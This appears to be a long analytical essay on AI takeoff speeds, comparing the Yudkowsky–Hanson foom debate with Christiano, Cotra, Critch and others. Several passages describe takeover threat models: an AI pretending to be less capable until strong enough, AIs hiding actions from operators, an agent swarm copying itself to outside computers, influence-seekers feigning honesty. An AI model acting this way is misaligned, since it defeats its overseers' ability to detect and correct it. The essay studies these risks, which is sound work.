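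Yudkowsky has since come to treat the current kind of AI as an urgent danger. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that recent machine learning seems to have brought within reach AI that can do anything a person can (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A year earlier, Hanson had suggested a century. This gap in timelines probably matters more to what each man wants people to do now than their disagreement about GPT-3.

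Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) review events since the publication of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a post of the same name, written for its first anniversary. (So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky.) They describe coding agents that automate hours of a programmer's work, and an Anthropic model that they say can hack as well as a nation state. They also recount several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. These incidents make Hanson's trust in watchful owners look less safe than it did in 2023. The events in the review involve products that competing companies sell to ordinary customers, which is much closer to the industry Hanson described than to a secret project in a basement. Yudkowsky is still as alarmed as before.

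Yudkowsky's debate in August 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, helps explain why. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), edited from the recording, the two men began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first was that today's institutions probably can't achieve "superalignment", which means getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what its makers intend. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's belief would be just as alarming if five companies built superintelligence in the same month as if only one did, so he doesn't need local foom to defend it.

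### Whether GPT-3 vindicated Yudkowsky

The blogger 1a3orn, who wrote *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument about designing cars. The closest passage compares an AI with humanlike skill in a single field to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI to do biology research at a human level without making it able to learn many other jobs.

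This predicts that capable AI will be broad, but not that its design will be simple. Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights were missing comes closer to predicting a simple design, and 1a3orn grants that the general tone of the debate favors him. But a machine can be complicated even if it relies on only a few insights, as rockets are even though a few principles explain how to steer them.

Yudkowsky may have made the car argument to Hanson somewhere else. Either way, Hanson's own words make Yudkowsky's claim stronger than the missing passage suggests. In 2017 Hanson still expected any system with abilities as broad as the economy's to be a complicated combination of many tools. GPT-3 was a single network of 96 similar layers. It was far less capable than the economy, but anyone who had believed Hanson should have been surprised by how much it could do.

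It is less clear what kind of generality GPT-3 had. OpenAI trained it on a large part of the web, along with books and Wikipedia, so it could discuss car design after training on a great deal of text about it, which the first people to build cars didn't have. GPT-3 showed that one model design can learn almost any subject if it gets enough text about it. Hanson can accept this and reply that the text is what he meant by content. For a foom in a basement, the AI would also have to master things that nobody has written down.

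To test the two views, someone could train one model on everything except chemistry and a second on everything, then give the first a short chemistry textbook. If the first model nearly caught up, general ability would account for most of its skill in chemistry, as Yudkowsky believes. If it stayed far behind, the thousands of other chemistry texts would have mattered a lot. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because the model had already read so much mathematics.

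### Scoring the 2008 predictions

Selective quotation can make either Hanson or Yudkowsky look right in 2008. In 2023, 1a3orn tried to avoid this by scoring only the collected debate, which runs to about 700 pages. The review mostly covers predictions that either man made more than once and that could be checked against strong evidence from the following fifteen years. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

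| What Yudkowsky expected, or later said he had expected | Whom 1a3orn favours |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI comes before whole-brain emulation | Yudkowsky, but only slightly |
| AIs can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little with the right architecture | Unclear |
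| Simple designs generalise widely | Unclear, as Yudkowsky probably didn't predict it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better" overall, but thought a reasonable person could judge the result anywhere from a draw to a large win for Hanson, depending on how they weighted the questions. Someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw, but 1a3orn thought the question of computing power mattered more.

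Hanson's three-to-two lead is thin, and the two predictions about sharing are almost the same. If they count as one, he and Yudkowsky are tied on the clear predictions. Yudkowsky had also softened his view on sharing by 2011, when he acknowledged that chess programs had benefited from each other's techniques. But the growth of computing power, which favours Hanson, deserves more weight than the other items because it was perhaps the most important development in AI in those fifteen years.

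1a3orn took the results as support for Hanson's preference for tested theories, since it is very easy to mistake a story fitted to the past for a tested theory. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would become more alike and that improvements would spread, and both happened. Yudkowsky reasoned from skull sizes and human evolution that computing power wouldn't matter much, and that prediction did badly. This is a good argument for Hanson's method, although Hanson was still wrong about Cyc.

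Readers disagreed most about insights. 1a3orn had sided with Hanson partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred small improvements. One commenter replied that the transformer's central idea is very simple and that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mainly in its computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy tricks, which developers later remove. The commenter was willing to bet that within two or three years a system would match GPT-4 with very simple code, no more computing power and at most two new ideas.

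DeepSeek-V3 arguably matched GPT-4 in December 2024, and by outside estimates it took much less computing power to train. But it combined several refinements of the transformer, and people could argue about whether those count as two ideas or ten. 1a3orn anticipated this problem and replied that Hanson and Yudkowsky were probably confused as well. Hanson looks right that many people in many places would make the improvements, while Yudkowsky looks right that the final design would be elegant.

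A later reviewer was harsher, writing that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out once the results are in, "it might have been astrology the whole time". Critics had said much the same about Yudkowsky's 2021 boast, and one demanded numerical forecasts that someone could score. A defender answered that the same critic was happy to share an equally unscored list of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Both complaints seem logically fair to me, and together they make the 2008 record only modest evidence about either man's judgement.

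1a3orn could only judge predictions that could already be checked, so the score also omits the main question of whether one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world.

### One language model and two forecasts

Someone describing today's language models to Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 could have said that several large companies would each sell a program that had learned mainly by predicting text. The program would write software, translate and answer medical questions. Training it would take an enormous data centre, and rivals would match each new version within months.

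| | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | The models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | An AI that can do skilled human work in one field could learn many others | Broad ability builds up from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge | One network works in many fields |
| Cost | A few deep insights, and perhaps only a desktop computer | Vast amounts of knowledge and computing power | Huge data centres and much of what people have written |
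| Makers | A small team with the right insights | An industry with customers and common standards | A few large companies with many customers |
| Rivals | Incompatible designs keep improvements in one project | Leaks and shared standards keep projects close | Followers are usually months behind |

Yudkowsky acted on his answer about the makers. In 2006 his institute said on its website that it was raising money to build a self-improving AI itself.

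Three of the four rows appear to favour Hanson, but they aren't independent. A program that needs a huge data centre will almost certainly come from a large company, and large companies need customers, whose use of the product helps rivals to copy it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the models' generality was three times as likely if Yudkowsky's view was right. Suppose also that their cost was five times as likely if Hanson's view was right, and the facts about makers and about rivals were each three times as likely. Treated as independent, the four rows favour Hanson by 15 to 1. If the last three are really one fact worth 5 to 1, his advantage shrinks to 1.7 to 1. Someone who found the generality ten times as likely on Yudkowsky's view would then favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

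Hanson and Yudkowsky can each honestly cite the same language model as evidence for his own view. Hanson can say that it came from an industry, was very expensive to build and gave nobody a lasting lead. Yudkowsky can say that one simple design learned to do many kinds of tasks, which is what he would expect if intelligence is a single thing that can be improved as a whole.

However, neither forecast was mainly about a program that people train and sell. Yudkowsky's was about what happens once AI does the research, so it can't be tested with a model whose successor still takes thousands of people to build. A better test would be whether the gap between the leading company and its rivals grows as AI takes over those people's work.

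## Whether continuous progress can still let one project dominate

Continuous AI progress could still let one project get far enough ahead to take over, though many people treat a continuous takeoff as the opposite of foom. Continuity doesn't determine how fast the whole transition goes or how much of the power ends up with one project. If AI capability doubled every week, progress could be smooth, yet a project eight weeks ahead of its rivals would be 256 times as capable as they were. And a sudden breakthrough would put nobody ahead if every company read about it the next morning.

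### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The best-known definition of slow takeoff comes from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, whom Astral Codex Ten describes as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times the current rate.

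The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. Christiano said that a slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, so weaker AI should already have transformed industry, science and armies by the time superintelligence arrives. In a fast takeoff, the weaker systems hardly matter. Growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between, and whoever builds the first general AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

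Christiano also argued that investors' incentives would prevent a large jump. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it, and made six months of "absurd profits". Investors would be foolish to skip that step.

Yudkowsky objected that this assumes an AI with most of the ideas will have most of the effects. He could think of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much. He also thought smooth improvement could produce sudden changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it, but one that is only slightly better at hiding, and can hide everything, may act.

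Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same point with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best strategy is to behave well for a year and perhaps pretend to be less clever than it is. Its abilities grow steadily throughout, but people see a quiet year followed by a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, guesses in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that preventing every takeover attempt by AIs not yet better than top human experts would remove only about a quarter of the risk, because in the other cases the AIs would wait until they were stronger.

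Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at greatest length about whether the evolution of humans from apes is evidence that AI could improve suddenly. A small change to an ape's brain seems to have led to spaceships, which doesn't look much like gradual progress in usefulness. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily miss a large improvement, while AI companies are trying to build useful systems and would make such an improvement as soon as they could. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows such a leap is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might stumble on something similar.

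Language models have mostly developed as Christiano expected. Companies sold each generation as soon as it was useful, and used the prospect of more sales to raise money for the next. But the models are still nowhere near making world output double in four years, so the central prediction in his essay remains untested.

It is also an odd test. Suppose the world economy grew by 3% in each of three years, by 83% in the fourth and by 100% in the fifth. This would count as a slow takeoff because output doubled over the first four years, even though nearly all of that growth came in the fourth. Larsen calls the threshold arbitrary and complains that people use "slow takeoff" to bring in unstated assumptions, such as that the public will notice the danger or that making AI safe will be easier. He prefers to ask how much time will pass between one milestone and another. One reader agreed that "fast"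 and "slow" are bad names but defended the distinction between smooth and sharp progress, saying it had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about a decade.

Some people treat AI companies' revenue as an earlier test. One defender of slow takeoff supposed that, if foom is right, general AI will earn somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before growth explodes, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion a year rules out two ranges, which multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion rules out four and multiplies the original odds by three. A critic replied that foom implies nothing about the revenue of ordinary AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. That is logically fair, but people who expect foom usually have some view about how much ordinary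 AI will achieve first, and rising revenue does count against anyone who expected it to achieve little.

### How a lead grows without a jump

Suppose a leader's AI doubles in capability every D months, and its rivals follow exactly the same path L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

| Capability doubles every | Rivals 6 months behind | Rivals 3 months behind | Rivals 1 month behind |
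|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 64 | 8 | 2 |

A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Even in the faster case, no system is more than twice as capable as the one released a month before. If spillover to rivals cuts the lead to one month, the leader is only twice as capable. The gap therefore depends on both the speed of progress and the amount of spillover, and a forecast of smooth progress doesn't specify either.

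In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that a takeoff lasting years could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. As progress speeds up, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger lead in technology. Suppose two projects follow the same smooth curve, with one always six months behind the other. The first doubling of capability takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as with Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival after its own first doubling, 2.8 times after its third and 17 times after its sixth.

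The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the lead stays constant, since copying may speed up along with everything else. A rival's automated researchers could study a new model as soon as it came out and reproduce its best features within days. The ratio stays fixed only if the lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time. That seems plausible for ideas, and more so for stolen files, which a thief can copy in hours. It is much less plausible for data centres and chip factories, which take months or years to build, so a lead in hardware is the most likely to grow.

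The significance of these ratios also depends on what they measure. If a company that is 64 times as capable can run 64 times as many equally good AI workers on the same chips, its advantage is enormous, but other resources can partly offset it. A rival with eight times as many chips would reduce the advantage to a factor of eight. In the earlier model of AI research, if the returns to effort have an exponent of 0.5, 64 times the effort makes research only eight times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find.

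### Turning a lead into control

To dominate, a project needs a lead large enough to overcome all the rivals who might combine against it. Suppose nine AI companies of equal size unite to stop a tenth, the leader. If the leader's AI workforce is twice as large as each of theirs, the coalition outnumbers it by more than four to one. If the leader's workforce is 64 times as large, it outnumbers the coalition by about seven to one. Counting workers probably overstates the coalition's strength. Nine average chess players who consult each other rarely beat a grandmaster, and a coalition also has to agree on what to do.

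Smooth progress at least gives the coalition time to form, as Hanson said of a two-year foom. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would similarly become obvious before it became disastrous, so people could test weaker AIs and governments could prepare. The drawback is that many companies and states would then influence the outcome, and none could steer it alone.

Yudkowsky doubted that the time would do much good. In his exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, and governments still didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of what they needed. A warning helps only if someone has the power and the will to act on it. It would help even less if every government saw the danger but each thought its own country's company should win.

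Gradual progress may also make the world harder to take over. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would find poorly secured chips that nobody had hacked yet and people whom no earlier AI had tried to manipulate. If somewhat weaker AIs come first, their owners can use them to secure the chips and teach people to recognise manipulation. Other weak AIs may already have hacked the most vulnerable systems. One reader pointed out that current models were already doing a little hacking and had harmed some users' mental health. The amount of protection depends on whether last month's AI can defend against this month's. It might if the newer system is twice as capable, but it can't be relied on to do so if the newer system is 64 times as capable.

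Hanson's other safeguard is trade. A leading company needs chips, electricity, customers and legal protection, and it can get very rich without conquering anyone, so its managers have good reasons to leave rivals alone, at least while the company still depends on other people. Yudkowsky's payoff table, in which takeover beat trade, applied to an AI that no longer depended on anyone. Continuous progress might delay the arrival of such an AI, but it doesn't rule it out.

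Kaj Sotala, who had summarised the 2008 debate for MIRI's e-book, argued in 2018 that the usual standard for danger was too high, because an AI could have enough power to cause a catastrophe without having enough to control the world. He called this level of power a "major strategic advantage". Similarly, a state can start a nuclear war that it can't win. Sotala also thought AIs could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff, for example if companies and armies gradually handed them more decisions because competitors were doing the same. A coalition formed to resist the AIs might then depend on them.

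A coalition of rival companies is therefore a good defence against a small lead, and perhaps a moderate one, as long as its members can act without the leader's AI. The historical examples that make Hanson's view attractive mostly involved small leads. Early industrial Britain, for example, didn't conquer the world, but its economy wasn't doubling every month with every other country half a year behind.

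### Whether slow adoption limits power

Even a huge lead in AI gives its owner little power if putting the AI to use takes decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of better AI methods from product development, people's decisions to use the products, and the spread of that use through society. Invention can be very fast while the other steps take decades.

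Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These numbers are more than two years old and are weaker evidence than the long history of earlier technologies.

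Learning from the real world is also slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers could not test unsafe cars on millions of roads. A hospital software company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests, which accidentally included data on whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

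Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They think AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, so they don't see faster research as dangerous in itself. If they are right, a company could be years ahead in research and still have to wait, like everyone else, for customers and armies to adopt its systems and for regulators to approve them.

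The argument works best for AI that needs other people's permission. A company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use AI in its own research, as Anthropic already does on a large scale. An AI that broke into power companies or banks would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it, because it would only have to take control of the computers they already use.

Yudkowsky agrees that adoption is slow. In his exchange with Christiano, he wrote that an AI able to design a vaccine in an hour would change little, since design was no longer what delayed vaccines. He uses this against Christiano, arguing that if laws and habits keep useful AI out of the economy, world output will stay on its usual path until a hostile AI is powerful enough to ignore the laws that hold honest companies back. Growth might then stay at 5% a year until everybody dies, without the four-year doubling of output that Christiano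 expected as a warning.

Dominance therefore depends on how soon better AI leads to better physical technology, especially weapons. Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff this way in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop materials, batteries, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make each year.

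If AI compresses ten years of progress into one, a six-month lead is worth five years, and armies have often survived being five years behind their rivals. If it compresses a hundred years into one, the same lead is worth fifty years, roughly the gap between the navies of 1895 and 1945. Cotra thinks the leader would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if six months were worth centuries. For six months to be worth two centuries, 400 years of progress would have to happen in one year.

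In what Cotra calls the classic fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology changes little. The AI then needs only weeks or days to develop things that would have taken people centuries. In her slow view, AI also accelerates its own progress, but only after robots and automated factories can make the chips, machines and power plants it depends on. People would see these changes before AI could fully replace scientists, though the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra thinks many people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all, and expect automated research to speed up technology modestly at most.

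The slow view makes it harder for one company to dominate, because chip factories and power plants are large, visible and easy to bomb, and their owners depend on long supply chains. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* thought the most important question about takeoff, after the speed of software progress, was how much such logistics would hold a superintelligence back. Nanotechnology that built whatever the AI needed from local materials would remove most of this obstacle. Yudkowsky has always given that possibility considerable weight. People who think it is fantasy have much more reason to expect that rivals will be able to respond.

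### Christiano from 2018 to 2026

Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance around the time of his exchange with Yudkowsky, according to Astral Codex Ten. He also accepted that powerful AI would help to develop better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth. But he argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, so the growth would build up over years. Yudkowsky replied that AI might go from mediocre to great in a month, or even an hour.

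Christiano was more dismissive of the basement scenario. In the online discussion around that exchange, he wrote that the 2008 debate had been about whether a small group could quickly take over the world. He said that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and that the idea of nine people taking over the world looked, if anything, even crazier than before. For him, the question was now whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion as it developed AI, which he called "just not the same game in any qualitative sense".

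Christiano's contrast gives a different picture of who builds AI and what they need. It counts against the idea that a few clever people are enough, but does much less to show that one organisation can't dominate. The world can see a $10 trillion company, tax it and inspect it. But growth from $10 trillion to $300 trillion takes only about five doublings, and if each took a month, the company could become more powerful than any government before parliament had passed a bill. Byrnes still expects something close to the original picture, but says in *Foom & Doom 1* that most AI safety researchers regard it as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already disproved.

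In an undated earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By November 2026 he headed the Alignment Research Center and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stressed to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he was speaking as a private citizen. He now saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He thought the danger over the next six to twelve months was already severe.

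He gave the same warning in three public lectures in Toronto that month. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and where a president would be as helpless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

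This very large change in his dates brings him close to Yudkowsky on how soon the danger arrives, but we can infer less from it about the speed of takeoff. Someone can expect superintelligence next year because AI has been improving smoothly but much faster than they predicted, and most of Christiano's reasons are of that kind. He pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His main short-term worry, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that automated AI research will rapidly increase the amount and quality of work that goes into improving AI.

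Christiano's new forecast is nevertheless hard to reconcile with his 2018 definition. If world output keeps growing by about 3% a year until superintelligence arrives in late 2027, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of that year. Otherwise the economy would have to respond slowly to superintelligence, as in Cotra's slow view, to leave time for the four-year doubling. Christiano can consistently say that he always gave fast takeoff a substantial probability. But in the future he now considers most urgent, people would get a much shorter economic warning than he used to expect.

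Other forecasters have also moved closer together on speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who agreed more than Patel had expected. Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040. Both thought even a 20% chance was high enough to need a plan.

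Christiano has not moved towards Yudkowsky on locality. He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because the improvements would soon spread. They leak even in normal conditions. Constantin reports that he told Patel "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If an American company paused because its AI had become dangerous, an adversary could steal the model or the methods and carry on. Yudkowsky argued almost the reverse in 2008, when he said that rivals would find each other's improvements useless.

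Christiano's takeover scenario starts inside one company. As *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines it, a swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains control of the company and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Because the AIs that dominate all come from one project, this is closer to foom than to Hanson's trading economy. But they succeed through their numbers and their access to computers, and the scenario doesn't need a secret design that other companies couldn't have copied.

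The outline gives no role to those other companies' AIs. If rivals were four months behind while capability doubled every month, their systems would be sixteen times less capable and might be unable to help. If they were a month behind, they might stop the swarm or join it. Christiano's warning therefore depends less on the size of the lead than Yudkowsky's original argument did, since several companies could each produce AIs with the goal of taking over. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the world he describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

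Christiano's remedy would also affect who ends up ahead. He wants companies to improve their security before they go further, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. Good security would let a careful company slow down without having its work stolen, and would also leave its rivals further behind. If capability later doubled every month, a company that extended its lead from one month to six by preventing theft would be 64 times as capable as its rivals instead of twice.

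## What scenarios with many AIs take from Hanson and what they reject

The swarm of AIs in Christiano's recent warning comes from a single company. Other accounts of AI risk have no leading company. They start with the kind of world Hanson expected, where many competing organisations use many AIs. Eric Drexler thought people could stay in control of such a world, but Christiano (in earlier work), Andrew Critch, and a group that includes Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas thought they might well lose control.

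### Drexler's AI services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, published a book-length report on superintelligence in 2019. According to Peter McCluskey's review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Drexler wanted to replace the picture of AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted. He described superhuman ability as a large collection of separate services, often from different companies. One service might translate, another write software, and others test that software and monitor it in use. Learning how to do a job would be a separate service from doing it.

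AI could still improve AI very quickly in this world, but developers would direct the work, using services as tools. No program would have to rewrite itself or have broad goals of its own. McCluskey said this took the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. Drexler accepted that it would become easier to build an agent that modifies itself, but thought the world would already have superintelligent services by then, so such an agent would offer little that people lacked.

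Hanson was sympathetic to Drexler's view, but in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he pointed out that they had different reasons for doubting that one AI would take over. Hanson thinks innovation rarely comes in big lumps, while Drexler thinks tasks rarely do. Either could be true without the other. A company could combine many small discoveries into one AI that does everything, or a single great discovery could improve many narrow services.

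Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably come first but expected unified agents to overtake them. He argued that deep learning usually works best when developers train one system on a whole job instead of dividing the job into parts that people understand. McCluskey worried that someone might not want to wait for human approval. If people had to approve every step of an AI project to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from an agent working alone.

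Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies. Economists have since learned that companies tend to do a job themselves when it needs close coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller companies are usually more efficient. Hanson expected AI to follow a similar pattern, and said that anyone who feared large AI companies should start with the policies that favour them, such as taxes on trade between companies but not within them.

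Shah's forecast has been more accurate so far, since one language model now does thousands of jobs that Drexler would have given to separate services. But people lose control in Drexler's scenario only if the services turn into something else or other people misuse them, so it was not a prediction of disaster.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) also rejected the usual story, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He assumed that companies and governments had already deployed AI throughout society, and described two ways this could go wrong.

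The first comes from measurement. AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages to learn which one wins Bob's vote, but trial and error won't show whether his vote would help create the society he wants. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper," the measures work well enough for a while, and people correct them when they don't. As AI gets better at raising the numbers, it finds more unwanted ways to do so. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Eventually people can no longer work out the corrections themselves, so they use AI for this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout. A country that tries to slow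 down falls behind economically and militarily.

The second failure, the "bang", involves AIs that want influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to AIs that do. It will also seem honest and harmless if developers prefer AIs that seem that way. Such AIs might be useful for years. Then a war or a cyberattack could make some automated systems fail when people can't manage without the rest. The other influence-seekers would no longer gain anything by behaving well. They don't need a joint plan, because the same crisis changes all their incentives at once.

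Many readers took the whimper to be a gentle alternative to a robot takeover. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman complained that its wording encouraged this mistake, citing a Vox article that described human irrelevance without robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the ending. He did expect a robot takeover, perhaps about a year after things went badly wrong, and said the period before it might look very short to an onlooker. The whimper could therefore fit within the two years Yudkowsky allowed for a foom.

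### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) imagined software that helps managers and turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, because they can agree on deals much faster than people can. Together they produce materials, buildings, electricity and machinery, until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch called this a "production web".

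The companies sell people very cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies aren't serving humanity, people depend on them and can't shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try harder to keep up. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules grow faster, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because whoever takes the next step gains a competitive advantage. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. Similarly, fixing one company's AI might not change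 the outcome.

Christiano was not convinced, because he thought the story required AI that was misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning it didn't try to do what the people it worked for wanted. An aligned AI could run a fully automated company, trade as fast as its rivals and reinvest nearly all its profits, but it would presumably warn the shareholders if they were running out of oxygen, and it could still let them decide how to use the proceeds.

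Critch replied that the company's board might slow it down. In his scenario, regular board meetings delay an automated chief executive, so the board tells it to stop asking. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board would like all the others to stop delegating this way, but they can't agree to do so. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, so small losses can add up. If each round of delegation preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, ten thousand rounds would preserve about 37%.

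This makes the story more plausible, though it still requires that the losses point in roughly the same direction and that nobody corrects them. It is easier to imagine a board giving up its weekly meetings than to imagine every board in the world keeping to that decision while its members run short of air.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the most general version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, which is easy to overlook because they have never run without them. AI could remove that need and weaken people's ability to steer.

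The process probably begins in the economy. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and their rivals are doing it. People stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes replacing workers even more attractive. Without wages, most people lose their main way of influencing what the economy produces.

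Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people live well on investments or government payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In their severe outcome, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas need human minds to spread. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it usually disappears with them. This limit no longer applies if AIs write, recommend and even consume much of the culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the articles became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then play Sydney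 after a few lines of prompting.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to shoot. This dependence is weaker in some oil-rich countries, where governments get their revenue from oil and have less reason to listen to their citizens. AI could weaken it in many more countries, while also supplying police and soldiers that don't refuse orders.

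Suppose taxes on people's work bring in 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike then threatens most of its budget. If taxes on AI companies later bring in 95%, the same strike threatens at most 5%, and the government may also have machines that can break it up. This could happen without any change to the laws on strikes and elections.

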